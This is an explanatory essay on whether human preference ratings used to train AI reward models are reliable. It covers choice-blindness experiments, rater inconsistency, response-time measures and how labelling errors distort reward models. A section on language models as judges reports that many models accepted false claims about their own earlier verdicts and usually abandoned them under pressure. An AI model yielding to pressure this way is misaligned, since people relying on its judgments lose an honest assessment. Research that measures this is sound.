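*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to giving people reasons before they rate. The researchers showed people questions with possible answers, plus GPT-4o's arguments for or against an answer, and asked how plausible the answer was. The arguments systematically shifted the ratings, so people's judgments were still open to reasons. But those reasons came from a language model, and raters who have to write down their own criteria might just describe what they already lean toward.

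A trial of whether stating criteria changes raters' choices would need a control group that answers twice without stating any. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of AI responses again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, although nobody had asked them to deliberate further. If raters in a trial stated their criteria in the second session and 32% of their choices changed, that change would not be evidence that stating criteria made a difference.

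## Swapped choices and the reasons people give

Raters may reason carefully before they choose and still be wrong afterward about what swayed them. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their choices since the 1970s, first by influencing the choices without people's knowledge and later by secretly swapping the chosen item for another.

### Stockings and faces

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. People described differences they thought they had seen, and nobody mentioned the pair's position. Nisbett and Wilson argued from this and other experiments that people typically lack introspective access to the processes behind their judgments, according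 to *Introspection* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

The pattern shows that position affected the group's choices, but it can't show whether any one person's explanation was false. Position may have made the last pair seem more finely knit. If so, someone who said she chose it for its finer knit was giving her actual reason, and was unaware only that this impression came from the pair's position.

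In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to test individuals' explanations for their choices. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

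Two people saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps to analyze. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13%, at the time. Counting every sign of suspicion from later interviews raised the figure to at most 26%. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Participants noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

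Independent judges rated the explanations of swapped and ordinary choices as equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations of swapped choices could only be about the new face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Others could only be about the original, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new picture looked solemn, so at least some people still had their original reasons in mind.

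Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that if false explanations look just like ordinary ones, people may be making up the ordinary ones too. A milder explanation is that people asked to explain a choice while holding a picture may simply describe what they like about it. This usually gives a reasonable answer when they are holding the picture they chose, because the features they like now are probably among those they liked a few seconds earlier, but it goes wrong when somebody has swapped the picture.

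### Reversed opinions

Choosing between strangers' faces hardly matters to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar test on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles and others rated political issues then in the Swedish news. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had peeled away, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

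Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, about three times the rate for faces. They noticed 49% of the reversals on political issues and 34% of those on principles. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a stronger opinion on the statement, but they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen either end of the scale.

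Hall and colleagues point out that their results are hard to reconcile with theories such as Haidt's, in which quick feelings drive moral judgments. If people had such feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. But the participants were looking at ratings they had filled in themselves, which was strong evidence that the views were theirs. Many of those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

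### Can a false choice change later preferences?

Wu cites experiments in which people who were given a face they hadn't chosen went on to prefer it in later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Some effects seem to last longer. In an experiment described in In-Mind's *It's your choice!*, people who didn't notice a change to their own symptom ratings were more likely to give higher ratings a week later.

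*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people also rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action, and this changed their later preferences. People apparently work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing.

Psychologists have much older evidence that choosing changes preferences, starting with a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. In the usual version, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists took this to mean that people adjust their tastes to justify their choices.

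Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because a choice also reveals a preference the person already had. In their simplest example, four-year-olds who had rated three stickers equally chose sticker A over sticker B, and then chose B over sticker C only 37% of the time. Rejecting B need not have made them like it less, because equal ratings rarely mean exactly equal liking. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders, and A comes before B in three of them: ABC, ACB and CAB. B comes before C in only one of those three, so children whose tastes never changed would be expected to choose B over C only about a third of the time.

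The argument for rankings is similar. Suppose 100 people each rank print X two places above print Y, and then 75 choose X and 25 choose Y. If their tastes don't change and errors in the rankings average out, X will still be two places ahead on average when everyone ranks the prints again. But the people who chose X probably liked it more all along, so they might now rank it three places ahead on average. The people who chose Y must then rank Y one place ahead on average, because (75 × 3 − 25 × 1) / 100 = 2. The chosen print has gained one place on its rival among people who chose X and three places among people who chose Y, an average gain of 1.5 places with no change in anyone's taste.

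Chen and Risen proved that this happens whenever rankings and choices both partly reflect stable preferences and the rankings contain some error. They then measured it by adding a control group that chose last. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterward.

| Experiment | Gain of the chosen print, choice before second ranking | Gain, choice after second ranking |
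|---|---|---|
| 80 students | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| 100 students, expecting to receive the print they chose | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

Choosing can't have caused the gains in the last column, because the students had not yet chosen. The difference between the groups was not significant in the first experiment and fell just short of significance in the second (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore change preferences, but by much less than the older method suggested.

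Researchers can also avoid the problem by getting everyone to make the same choice while still feeling free, so that the choice doesn't depend on individual tastes. Swapping choices also works, because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. But people who miss a swap may be those who cared least and were most likely to change their answer anyway. To avoid this bias, researchers have to compare all swapped trials, including those where people noticed the swap, with ordinary ones.

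If choosing does change taste, a rater's hundredth comparison depends partly on the 99 before it, so one person's comparisons aren't fully independent measurements.

### Noticing without saying so

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment but changed how they asked about one of the three swaps. The experimenter handed the picture back face down and interviewed the participant about what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling as she made her choice, steering her away from general justifications. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after this interview, but did about as poorly as those in the original experiment without it.

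Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with expert guidance, but their detection rate shows only that people remember more about their choices than the usual procedure reveals. The interview gave the participant time to go over the original face before she saw the wrong one, so she could have spotted the swap even if her account of her reasons was mistaken. In the usual procedure, participants see the wrong face before they have a chance to recall the original.

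People may also notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with 64 people, swapping eight of each person's 30 choices. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterward, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

Participants later picked out 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils had widened after unmentioned swaps too. Some said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the mismatches were part of the experiment.

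The rate depended heavily on the pictures. Participants later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned when the pictures were color photographs, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment. A few of the face swaps they identified were probably lucky guesses, since they also picked about 9% of the unswapped face pairs. So participants had noticed most of the swaps they did not mention in the memorable color photographs, but perhaps only a minority of those in the faces.

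In the experiment with photographs, ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. Eight of them said afterward that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. This suggests that people are less blind to swaps than they appear, but also that their explanations are less reliable, because some will justify a choice they know they did not make if the task seems to call for it.

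### Swapping AI answers

Wu adapted the method to RLHF in March 2026. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a dataset that Anthropic released for training reward models. After some choices, Wu showed the rater a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the answer shown was the one the rater had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B.

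In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, the rater did not object. Language models sorted the written justifications by which answer they fit, and Wu reports checking all the results manually:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer the rater originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
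| Generic, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a rater chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title, "morning star", with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The rater praised this second answer for being specific and accurate.

Such cases were less common than the 91% figure might suggest. Excluding objections, 111 justifications were specific enough to match to one answer, and 62% of those fit the answer the rater had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Some of these raters may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, and others may have written from memory and barely looked at the page. Eleven raters objected at least once, and another nine described the swaps only in the final questionnaire, so 40% of the raters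 showed some awareness of them.

### What the swap can and can't show

Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but don't object "produce the same corrupted training signal" as raters who don't notice. But the swap happened on the justification page, after the rater had clicked. If the goldfish rater clicks on poem B and the next page shows her poem A, the recorded label is still B, the poem she preferred, so her failure to object doesn't make the label wrong.

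A developer would get a wrong label only if the rater could edit her choice afterward and changed it to match the false display. Wu's experiment doesn't measure how often raters click the wrong answer in ordinary work. Neither do Wu's further experiments, which deliberately reverse labels to test the effect on reward models.

The experiment also can't show that raters choose before they deliberate. The goldfish rater could weigh the poems for ten seconds, choose B, and then praise A's rhymes when the page shows her A. That explanation is post hoc, because A's rhymes can't be why she chose B. But the experimenter made it post hoc by swapping the poems, so we can't infer from it whether she would have given her real reason if the page had shown B.

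Wu's results show that a false display can make raters give reasons that don't match their actual choice, and that this happened in at least a fifth of trials. The results are weak evidence about whether a preference existed beforehand. A rater with no real preference would have little reason to object to the swap, but a rater with a stable preference could also miss it if she had forgotten the exact wording. She might still pick B if she saw both poems side by side again.

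Memory probably matters a great deal here. Raters had seen each pair once, and the two answers often overlapped because they responded to the same question. To object, a rater had to remember which answer she had chosen and trust her memory over what the screen showed. This gets harder with time. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), people making one type of face-recognition decision missed about a third of swaps when they saw the result immediately, but 68% when they saw it 48 hours later.

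Wu's raters also had little at stake, and many of the pairs were probably close. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The evidence on stakes is mixed. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, but in their own experiment a chance to win money made no significant difference. Wu acknowledges that professional raters often keep both answers on screen while they write. This should make a swap much easier to catch.

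### Language models as judges

Developers could avoid the quirks of human memory by having language models compare answers instead. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers each, then calmly told them they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time.

Most of the models therefore did far better than the human raters, but their task was easier because their original choice was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a label at first, without reasoning, four of them became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Pressure worked even better than misinformation. The typical model gave in 91% of the time when Wu said the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering.

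These models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and developers have since released newer ones, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges. As with the human raters, each challenge came after the model had given its verdict, which also limits the conclusion. The results are a good reason not to show a judge anyone else's opinion before it answers, but they don't show whether a model's first verdict is a better or worse label than a person's.

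### What written reasons are good for

Some developers collect a written reason with each label. It is safest to treat these reasons as claims about the answers. If a rater writes that an answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, a developer can check the date, and the correction is useful whether or not the error influenced her choice.

The reasons are much less reliable as a record of what influenced the choice. If many raters write "fresher imagery", a developer shouldn't conclude that they reward imagery. A better test would be to vary one feature at a time, such as an answer's length or its position on the screen, and see whether the choices change. The stocking experiment found an effect of position this way, although nobody had mentioned position as a reason.

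A confident or detailed explanation isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Judges in Johansson and colleagues' experiment found no difference in confidence or detail between explanations of real and swapped choices, and Wu found none in length or writing time. The content can still reveal some mistakes. In 43.5% of the justifications from Wu's swapped trials, raters either objected or gave reasons that fit the answer that was not on the screen. If raters react to their own misclicks as they did to the swaps, checking justifications for either sign could catch at most that share of misclicks. It would miss the rest, including those that raters justified with only generic praise.

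Developers who want reasons closer to the actual decision could ask raters to write them before choosing, while both answers are visible. A false display of their choice can't mislead raters at that stage, and what they write can still affect the choice, although an early leaning may influence the reasons they give.

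## Asking the same person again: consistency and response times

The reasons people give for a choice are a poor guide to whether they would make it again, so researchers have to repeat the question to find out. A single click on poem B could come from a settled taste, a slight leaning or a guess. A stable preference should produce the same answer on another day, or when the question is asked in equivalent words. In the original gaze-cascade research, people who judged the same faces a day later reversed nearly a quarter of their choices.

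Repeating a comparison can mislead in both directions. A rater may give the same answer twice only because she remembers the first one, or because the same line of the poem catches her eye again. And if her preference is real but slight, she will sometimes pick the other poem.

### Reversals and non-attitudes

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank the same two options differently depending on how the researcher asks. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. These preference reversals are hard to explain if each person has one fixed ranking that both questions reveal. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. A question about price, for instance,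 draws attention to the amount of money. Similarly, a rater might choose poem B over poem A but give poem A the higher score out of 100.

The political scientist Philip Converse had reported a more extreme problem in 1964. He compared the same people's answers to the same political questions on separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the answers were only weakly related on several issues, which suggested that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later surveys found that results shift sharply when people can say "I don't know." But a person's answers may also be unstable because she has conflicting considerations, rather than no opinion, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first.

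Constructed preferences and non-attitudes can produce the same inconsistent answers. The difference matters for training because only constructed preferences carry some information about what a rater cares about.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models. Participants rated each model response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

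Software found 683 cases in which the same person had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the scores were at least 15 points apart. But about half of these 136 involved answers that were not identical, and only 44 matched exactly in the user's message, the answer and the model that wrote it. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted those 44 into four types:

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
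|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points | A standard reply to "Hello," scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | 31.0 points | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

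The researchers inferred these types mostly from the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting. This is plausible, but it means the strong link between content and type results partly from the method. They also sorted only the inconsistent repeats, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

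The greeting scores may also have varied because participants scored each greeting relative to the others on the screen. At the start of a PRISM conversation, they saw up to four answers from different models, so the same greeting could be the best of four in one conversation and the worst in another. It would still be a mistake to treat such a score as a fixed measure of quality, but the variation wouldn't mean that the person had answered at random.

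Some of the 44 cases may be identical answers that participants saw side by side, rather than the same answer seen at different times. After the first turn, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two answers from the same model, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?", which makes this explanation more likely. Different scores for identical answers shown together would show that people use the slider imprecisely, not that their preferences had changed.

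Ghafouri and colleagues also checked a much wider pool of PRISM ratings and found gaps of at least 15 points in 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs. That pool may include different answers to the same message, in which case many of the gaps could be there just because people liked one answer better than another.

### Rewording the question

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of requests that software had identified as similar. In 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%), the same person's scores for the two requests differed by at least 15 points.

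That figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one request to be more harmful. Their detailed results show that in about 106 of the 240 comparisons, or over 40%, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as she should have. A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. By that count, 78 comparisons were inconsistent, or 11.6% of the total.

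The three equivalent pairs are more informative:

| Subject of both requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the app and reactor requests. On the app requests, some raters scored one wording higher and some the other, so the differences almost canceled out in the averages. On the reactor requests, however, the wording moved the average by 15 points. One rater gave 100 to the first wording and 0 to the second. Collecting more ratings would even out the differences on the app requests but not on the reactor requests.

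Some raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. Three equivalent pairs are also too few to show how often wording shifts a whole group's judgment.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. If so, these labels depend on which raters a developer keeps.

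Here, however, "inconsistent" refers to how much a rater's scores varied across requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers grouped the requests by theme and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as they did across unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

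Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, because Li and colleagues had a language model write versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives 20 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a dangerous one can therefore look less consistent on this measure than a rater who gives both questions 90.

This may help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness. But people who rate nearly everything on an alarming theme as harmful would also give consistent, high scores, without having more stable preferences.

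The number of changed verdicts is also uncertain. In the simulation behind the claim, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent raters were counted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones were. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing the less consistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, close to the reported figure.

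Some verdicts would flip even if the researchers removed raters at random. If 55 out of 100 raters call a request harmful, removing 50 of them at random reverses the majority about 12% of the time and produces a tie another 10% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so close votes were likely. A fair test would compare the number of observed flips with the number expected from random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

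### Repeating a comparison

A change in scores may not mean a change in preference. Someone who scores an answer 54 one day and 87 the next may prefer it to the alternative both times, but score more generously on the second day. Direct evidence about RLHF has to come from repeated pairwise comparisons.

In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68% of their choices. They were comparing answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, so they probably cared more about the answers than a contractor would about two goldfish poems. They had also rated the strength of each preference, and they repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Raters could also answer "about the same," so some of the 32% that didn't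 match may have become ties instead of reversals.

Even if every mismatch was a reversal, the 68% figure is as ambiguous as the reversal rate for faces. People might have a moderate preference in every pair and follow it 80% of the time, or have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and guess in the rest. Asking a third time would not separate the two cases, but asking a fourth time would:

| Answers to the same pair | Moderate preference in every pair | Firm in 36%, guessing in 64% |
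|---|---|---|
| Two out of two match | 68% | 68% |
| Three out of three match | 52% | 52% |
| Four out of four match | 41% | 44% |
| Four split two against two | 15% | 24% |

A developer would need four independent answers on each of many pairs to tell which case is closer to the truth, and the answers would not be independent if raters remembered their earlier ones.

Researchers rarely ask the same rater the same question even twice. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers had no use for such a measure, but 56 is still very few. Most of the 56 seem to have repeated the question within a single session, when raters could easily have remembered their first answer. Two of them compared different intervals, one from minutes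 to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew, so a retest rate is hard to interpret without knowing the interval.

### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Repeated questions also help explain why raters disagree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect either chance or settled differences in taste. Abercrombie and colleagues propose measuring both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time. If raters disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, they probably have different and fairly stable views. If they don't repeat their own answers either, the task may be ambiguous or difficult, or they may not be paying attention.

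In evaluations of machine translation, Lommel, Burchardt and Popovic report that agreement between raters did not exceed a kappa of 0.40 in one series of tests, while raters' agreement with themselves reached at most 0.65. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. If a task has three equally common answers, these figures correspond to raw agreement of 60% and 77%. Some of the disagreement between raters was probably stable, because they were more consistent with themselves than with each other, but they were still inconsistent enough that chance played a part too.

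People can be much more consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again later in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But raters agreed only modestly with one another about how similar the answers were in meaning (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They seem to interpret similarity differently from one another, but each in a stable way. This doesn't show that preferences are equally stable, and a one-point change in a preference could turn "slightly better" into "about the same."

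Group preferences can be steady even when individuals' choices aren't. If each person picks the same option 60% of the time, a large group will reliably favor it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its pairwise judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 in one version of the task and 0.966 in another, where 1 would mean perfectly matching results. But both halves used the same interface, so they would share any bias it introduced. The benchmark randomized the order of the answers, which guards against bias from their position but not from wording that pushes everyone the same way.

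Basic consistency checks would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents per judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That many is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. If a rater's true consistency is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about ten percentage points.

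### Measuring strength by speed

Because people decide faster when one option seems much better, response times could provide information about the strength of a preference that clicks alone don't capture. In the accumulation model, the mean decision time T is B/m times tanh(mB/s²), where m is the drift, B the threshold and s the strength of the noise. The formula for P, the chance of choosing the better option, is equivalent to 2P − 1 = tanh(mB/s²). Dividing this by T cancels the tanh term:

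(2P − 1) / T = m / B

This ratio measures the strength of the preference relative to the amount of evidence the rater requires. Here are two examples with B and s both set to 1:

| | Weaker preference | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2 | 3 |
| Chooses the better option | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Mean decision time | 0.48 s | 0.33 s |
| Estimated drift | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Estimate if each time includes a 0.7 s delay | 0.82 | 0.96 |

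The second preference is one and a half times as strong as the first, but people's choices barely differ. In 50 comparisons of each kind, people would pick the worse option about 0.9 times on average in the first case and 0.1 times in the second. The average decision times differ by 0.15 seconds, while chance would typically move each average by only 0.03 to 0.05 seconds.

The last row shows the effect of including the time people need to see the options and press a key. If researchers fail to subtract a delay of 0.7 seconds, the second preference looks only 1.18 times as strong as the first. A cautious rater whose evidence threshold is twice as high will also appear to have preferences that are half as strong.

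Several recent papers, including one by Sawarni and colleagues, apply this idea to preference learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to a new type of person from example comparisons. It proves that choices alone are not always enough, and that adding response times solves the problem under the accumulation model, because choices and response times together give a signal proportional to the difference in reward.

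Echenique and colleagues address raters who disagree. Suppose three raters slightly prefer poem A, each with a drift of 0.5, while a fourth strongly prefers B, with a drift of 3. If all four judge the pair many times, A gets 55% of the clicks, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled clicks would score A higher, even though the average drift favors B. The fourth rater's stronger preference shows in her response times, which average 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.92 for the others.

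Dividing the group's average choice by its average response time doesn't solve the problem, because the result still favors A. In this example, we have to apply the formula to each rater separately and then average the estimates, which is difficult if each person judges a pair only once. And if raters' thresholds differ, an impulsive rater will count for more than a careful one with the same preference.

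*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength, but acknowledges that the relationship is complex. For example, someone who clicks quickly because she wants to finish can appear to have a strong preference. One fast click isn't enough to tell the difference, but if she judged the same pair repeatedly, her choices would split about evenly and the formula would give a value near zero.

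### When reading takes most of the time

The delay is much longer when raters compare text. The answers in Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' eye-tracking study averaged 58 words, so reading two of them at four words per second takes 29 seconds. If that delay replaced the 0.7 seconds in the worked example, the stronger preference would look only 1.04 times as strong as the weaker one. If the answers in the stronger preference's comparison were also twice as long, that preference would look about half as strong as the weaker one.

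Real decisions about text probably take longer than half a second, so the distortion would usually be smaller. Researchers could also estimate reading time from the number of words and subtract it. But people read at different speeds, skim some answers and reread others, so the estimate could easily be several seconds off. That error might be larger than the difference in decision time between a strong preference and a weak one.

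Subtracting reading time also assumes that people read first and decide afterward. The goldfish rater may start leaning toward poem B while she is still reading it, or notice a serious mistake in the first answer before opening the second. Some of her reading time is then also decision time. Echenique and colleagues note that an extended version of the model allows for the time people need to process the options, but a single fixed allowance would not separate reading from deciding when the two overlap.

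Eye tracking might help show when raters form a preference, but the existing recordings don't settle this. In the study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 24 people saw one answer at a time, rated each and then chose between them. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. But "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset's labels, not the readers' own choices, so the difference can't show when readers began to favor the answer they picked. The preferred answers were also longer, so total time on an answer partly reflects its length.

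Timing only the final choice in a layout like this would exclude most of the reading time. It would probably also exclude much of the deliberation, because participants had already rated both answers by then.

Some researchers add eye-tracking signals to reward models, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved accuracy. Because recordings are expensive, researchers often use synthetic gaze, which software predicts from the text. Synthetic gaze may help a reward model identify words that people find difficult or important, but it can't show when a particular rater decided, because it isn't based on recordings of her eye movements.

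For long answers, asking raters how strong their preference is may be simpler. In the three-day retest, people were more likely to repeat a choice if they had rated the chosen answer "much better," although the sample was small. Where interfaces already collect these ratings, developers would only need to keep them instead of discarding them.

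## What a reward model recovers from such comparisons

Training uses only a rater's clicks, so what happens in her mind can affect a reward model only by changing how often she clicks on each answer. We can therefore take the findings so far one at a time, suppose that each is true of raters, and work out how it would change the scores.

### Early commitment and shifting attention

Suppose the goldfish rater always commits to a poem a second before she clicks, and thinks consciously about it only afterward. Her choices still follow the logistic rule that evidence accumulation shares with the Bradley-Terry model, so early commitment alone doesn't harm what the reward model learns. If she collects less evidence because she commits early, the scores move closer together. In the coin game, stopping at a lead of five instead of ten cut the score gap from 2 to 1, but heads still scored higher.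 Reasons she invents after the click affect the reward model only if developers train it on them.

A preference that she constructs on the spot also produces a definite share of clicks, but that share is an average over what happens to stand out to her. Suppose she picks B 90% of the time when she notices the line about the fish's memory, and 40% of the time when she notices the rhythm of A. If each happens equally often, B gets 65% of the clicks and the reward model scores B 0.62 higher than A. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) model raters' preferences as dependent on their state at the time. A different mix of states among the raters would have produced a different score.

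### Random errors

Now suppose that a fraction e of clicks come out wrong, whatever the pair. If P is the share of clicks B would get without errors, B keeps most of those clicks and gains some that should have gone to A:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

The table shows the effect when e is 0.3. The gap is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's share to A's.

| Share for B without errors | Gap | Share for B with 30% errors | Gap |
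|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

B is still the favorite in every row, but the gaps between the two options shrink, and the largest gaps shrink the most. With 30% errors, no answer can get more than 70% of the clicks, so no gap can exceed 0.85.

The errors also make the gaps inconsistent with each other. If B beats A by 1.10 and C beats B by 1.10, C should beat A by 2.20. With the errors, the first two gaps add up to 0.81, but the clicks between C and A imply a gap of 0.66. No set of scores matches all three gaps, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

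Errors also make each click less informative. With 30% errors, a developer needs eight times as many comparisons to estimate the 75% share as precisely. If she knows the error rate, she can reverse the formula to recover that share. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This corresponds to an e of 0.05, since half of the random answers match the rater's own choice.

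The smaller gaps matter when developers use the scores to train a language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the odds of producing one answer instead of another by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.5, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the better answer by nine, and a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by only 2.25. Developers could restore the larger effect by lowering λ to about 0.18, but that would also amplify any mistakes in the scores.

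### A pull in one direction

Layout, order and wording can push many raters the same way. The simplest way to represent this is to add a constant b to the score difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + b)))

If two answers are equally good but the pull gives A 53% of the clicks, b is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. A three-point shift from 50% is roughly what Bhatnagar and Orquin found when they pooled experiments that steered people's attention. The figure is only an illustration here, because it comes from consumer-type choices, such as between snacks or pictures, not text.

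Like any bias that raters share, b does not shrink as developers collect more data. A three-point bias could be mistaken for chance in a small sample, but in a large one it looks like a well-established preference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned about raters who work under sustained stress. They assume that a fifth of comparisons come from raters whose stress moves their choices by 15 points, which gives the same three-point shift. They present the whole idea as a hypothesis to test.

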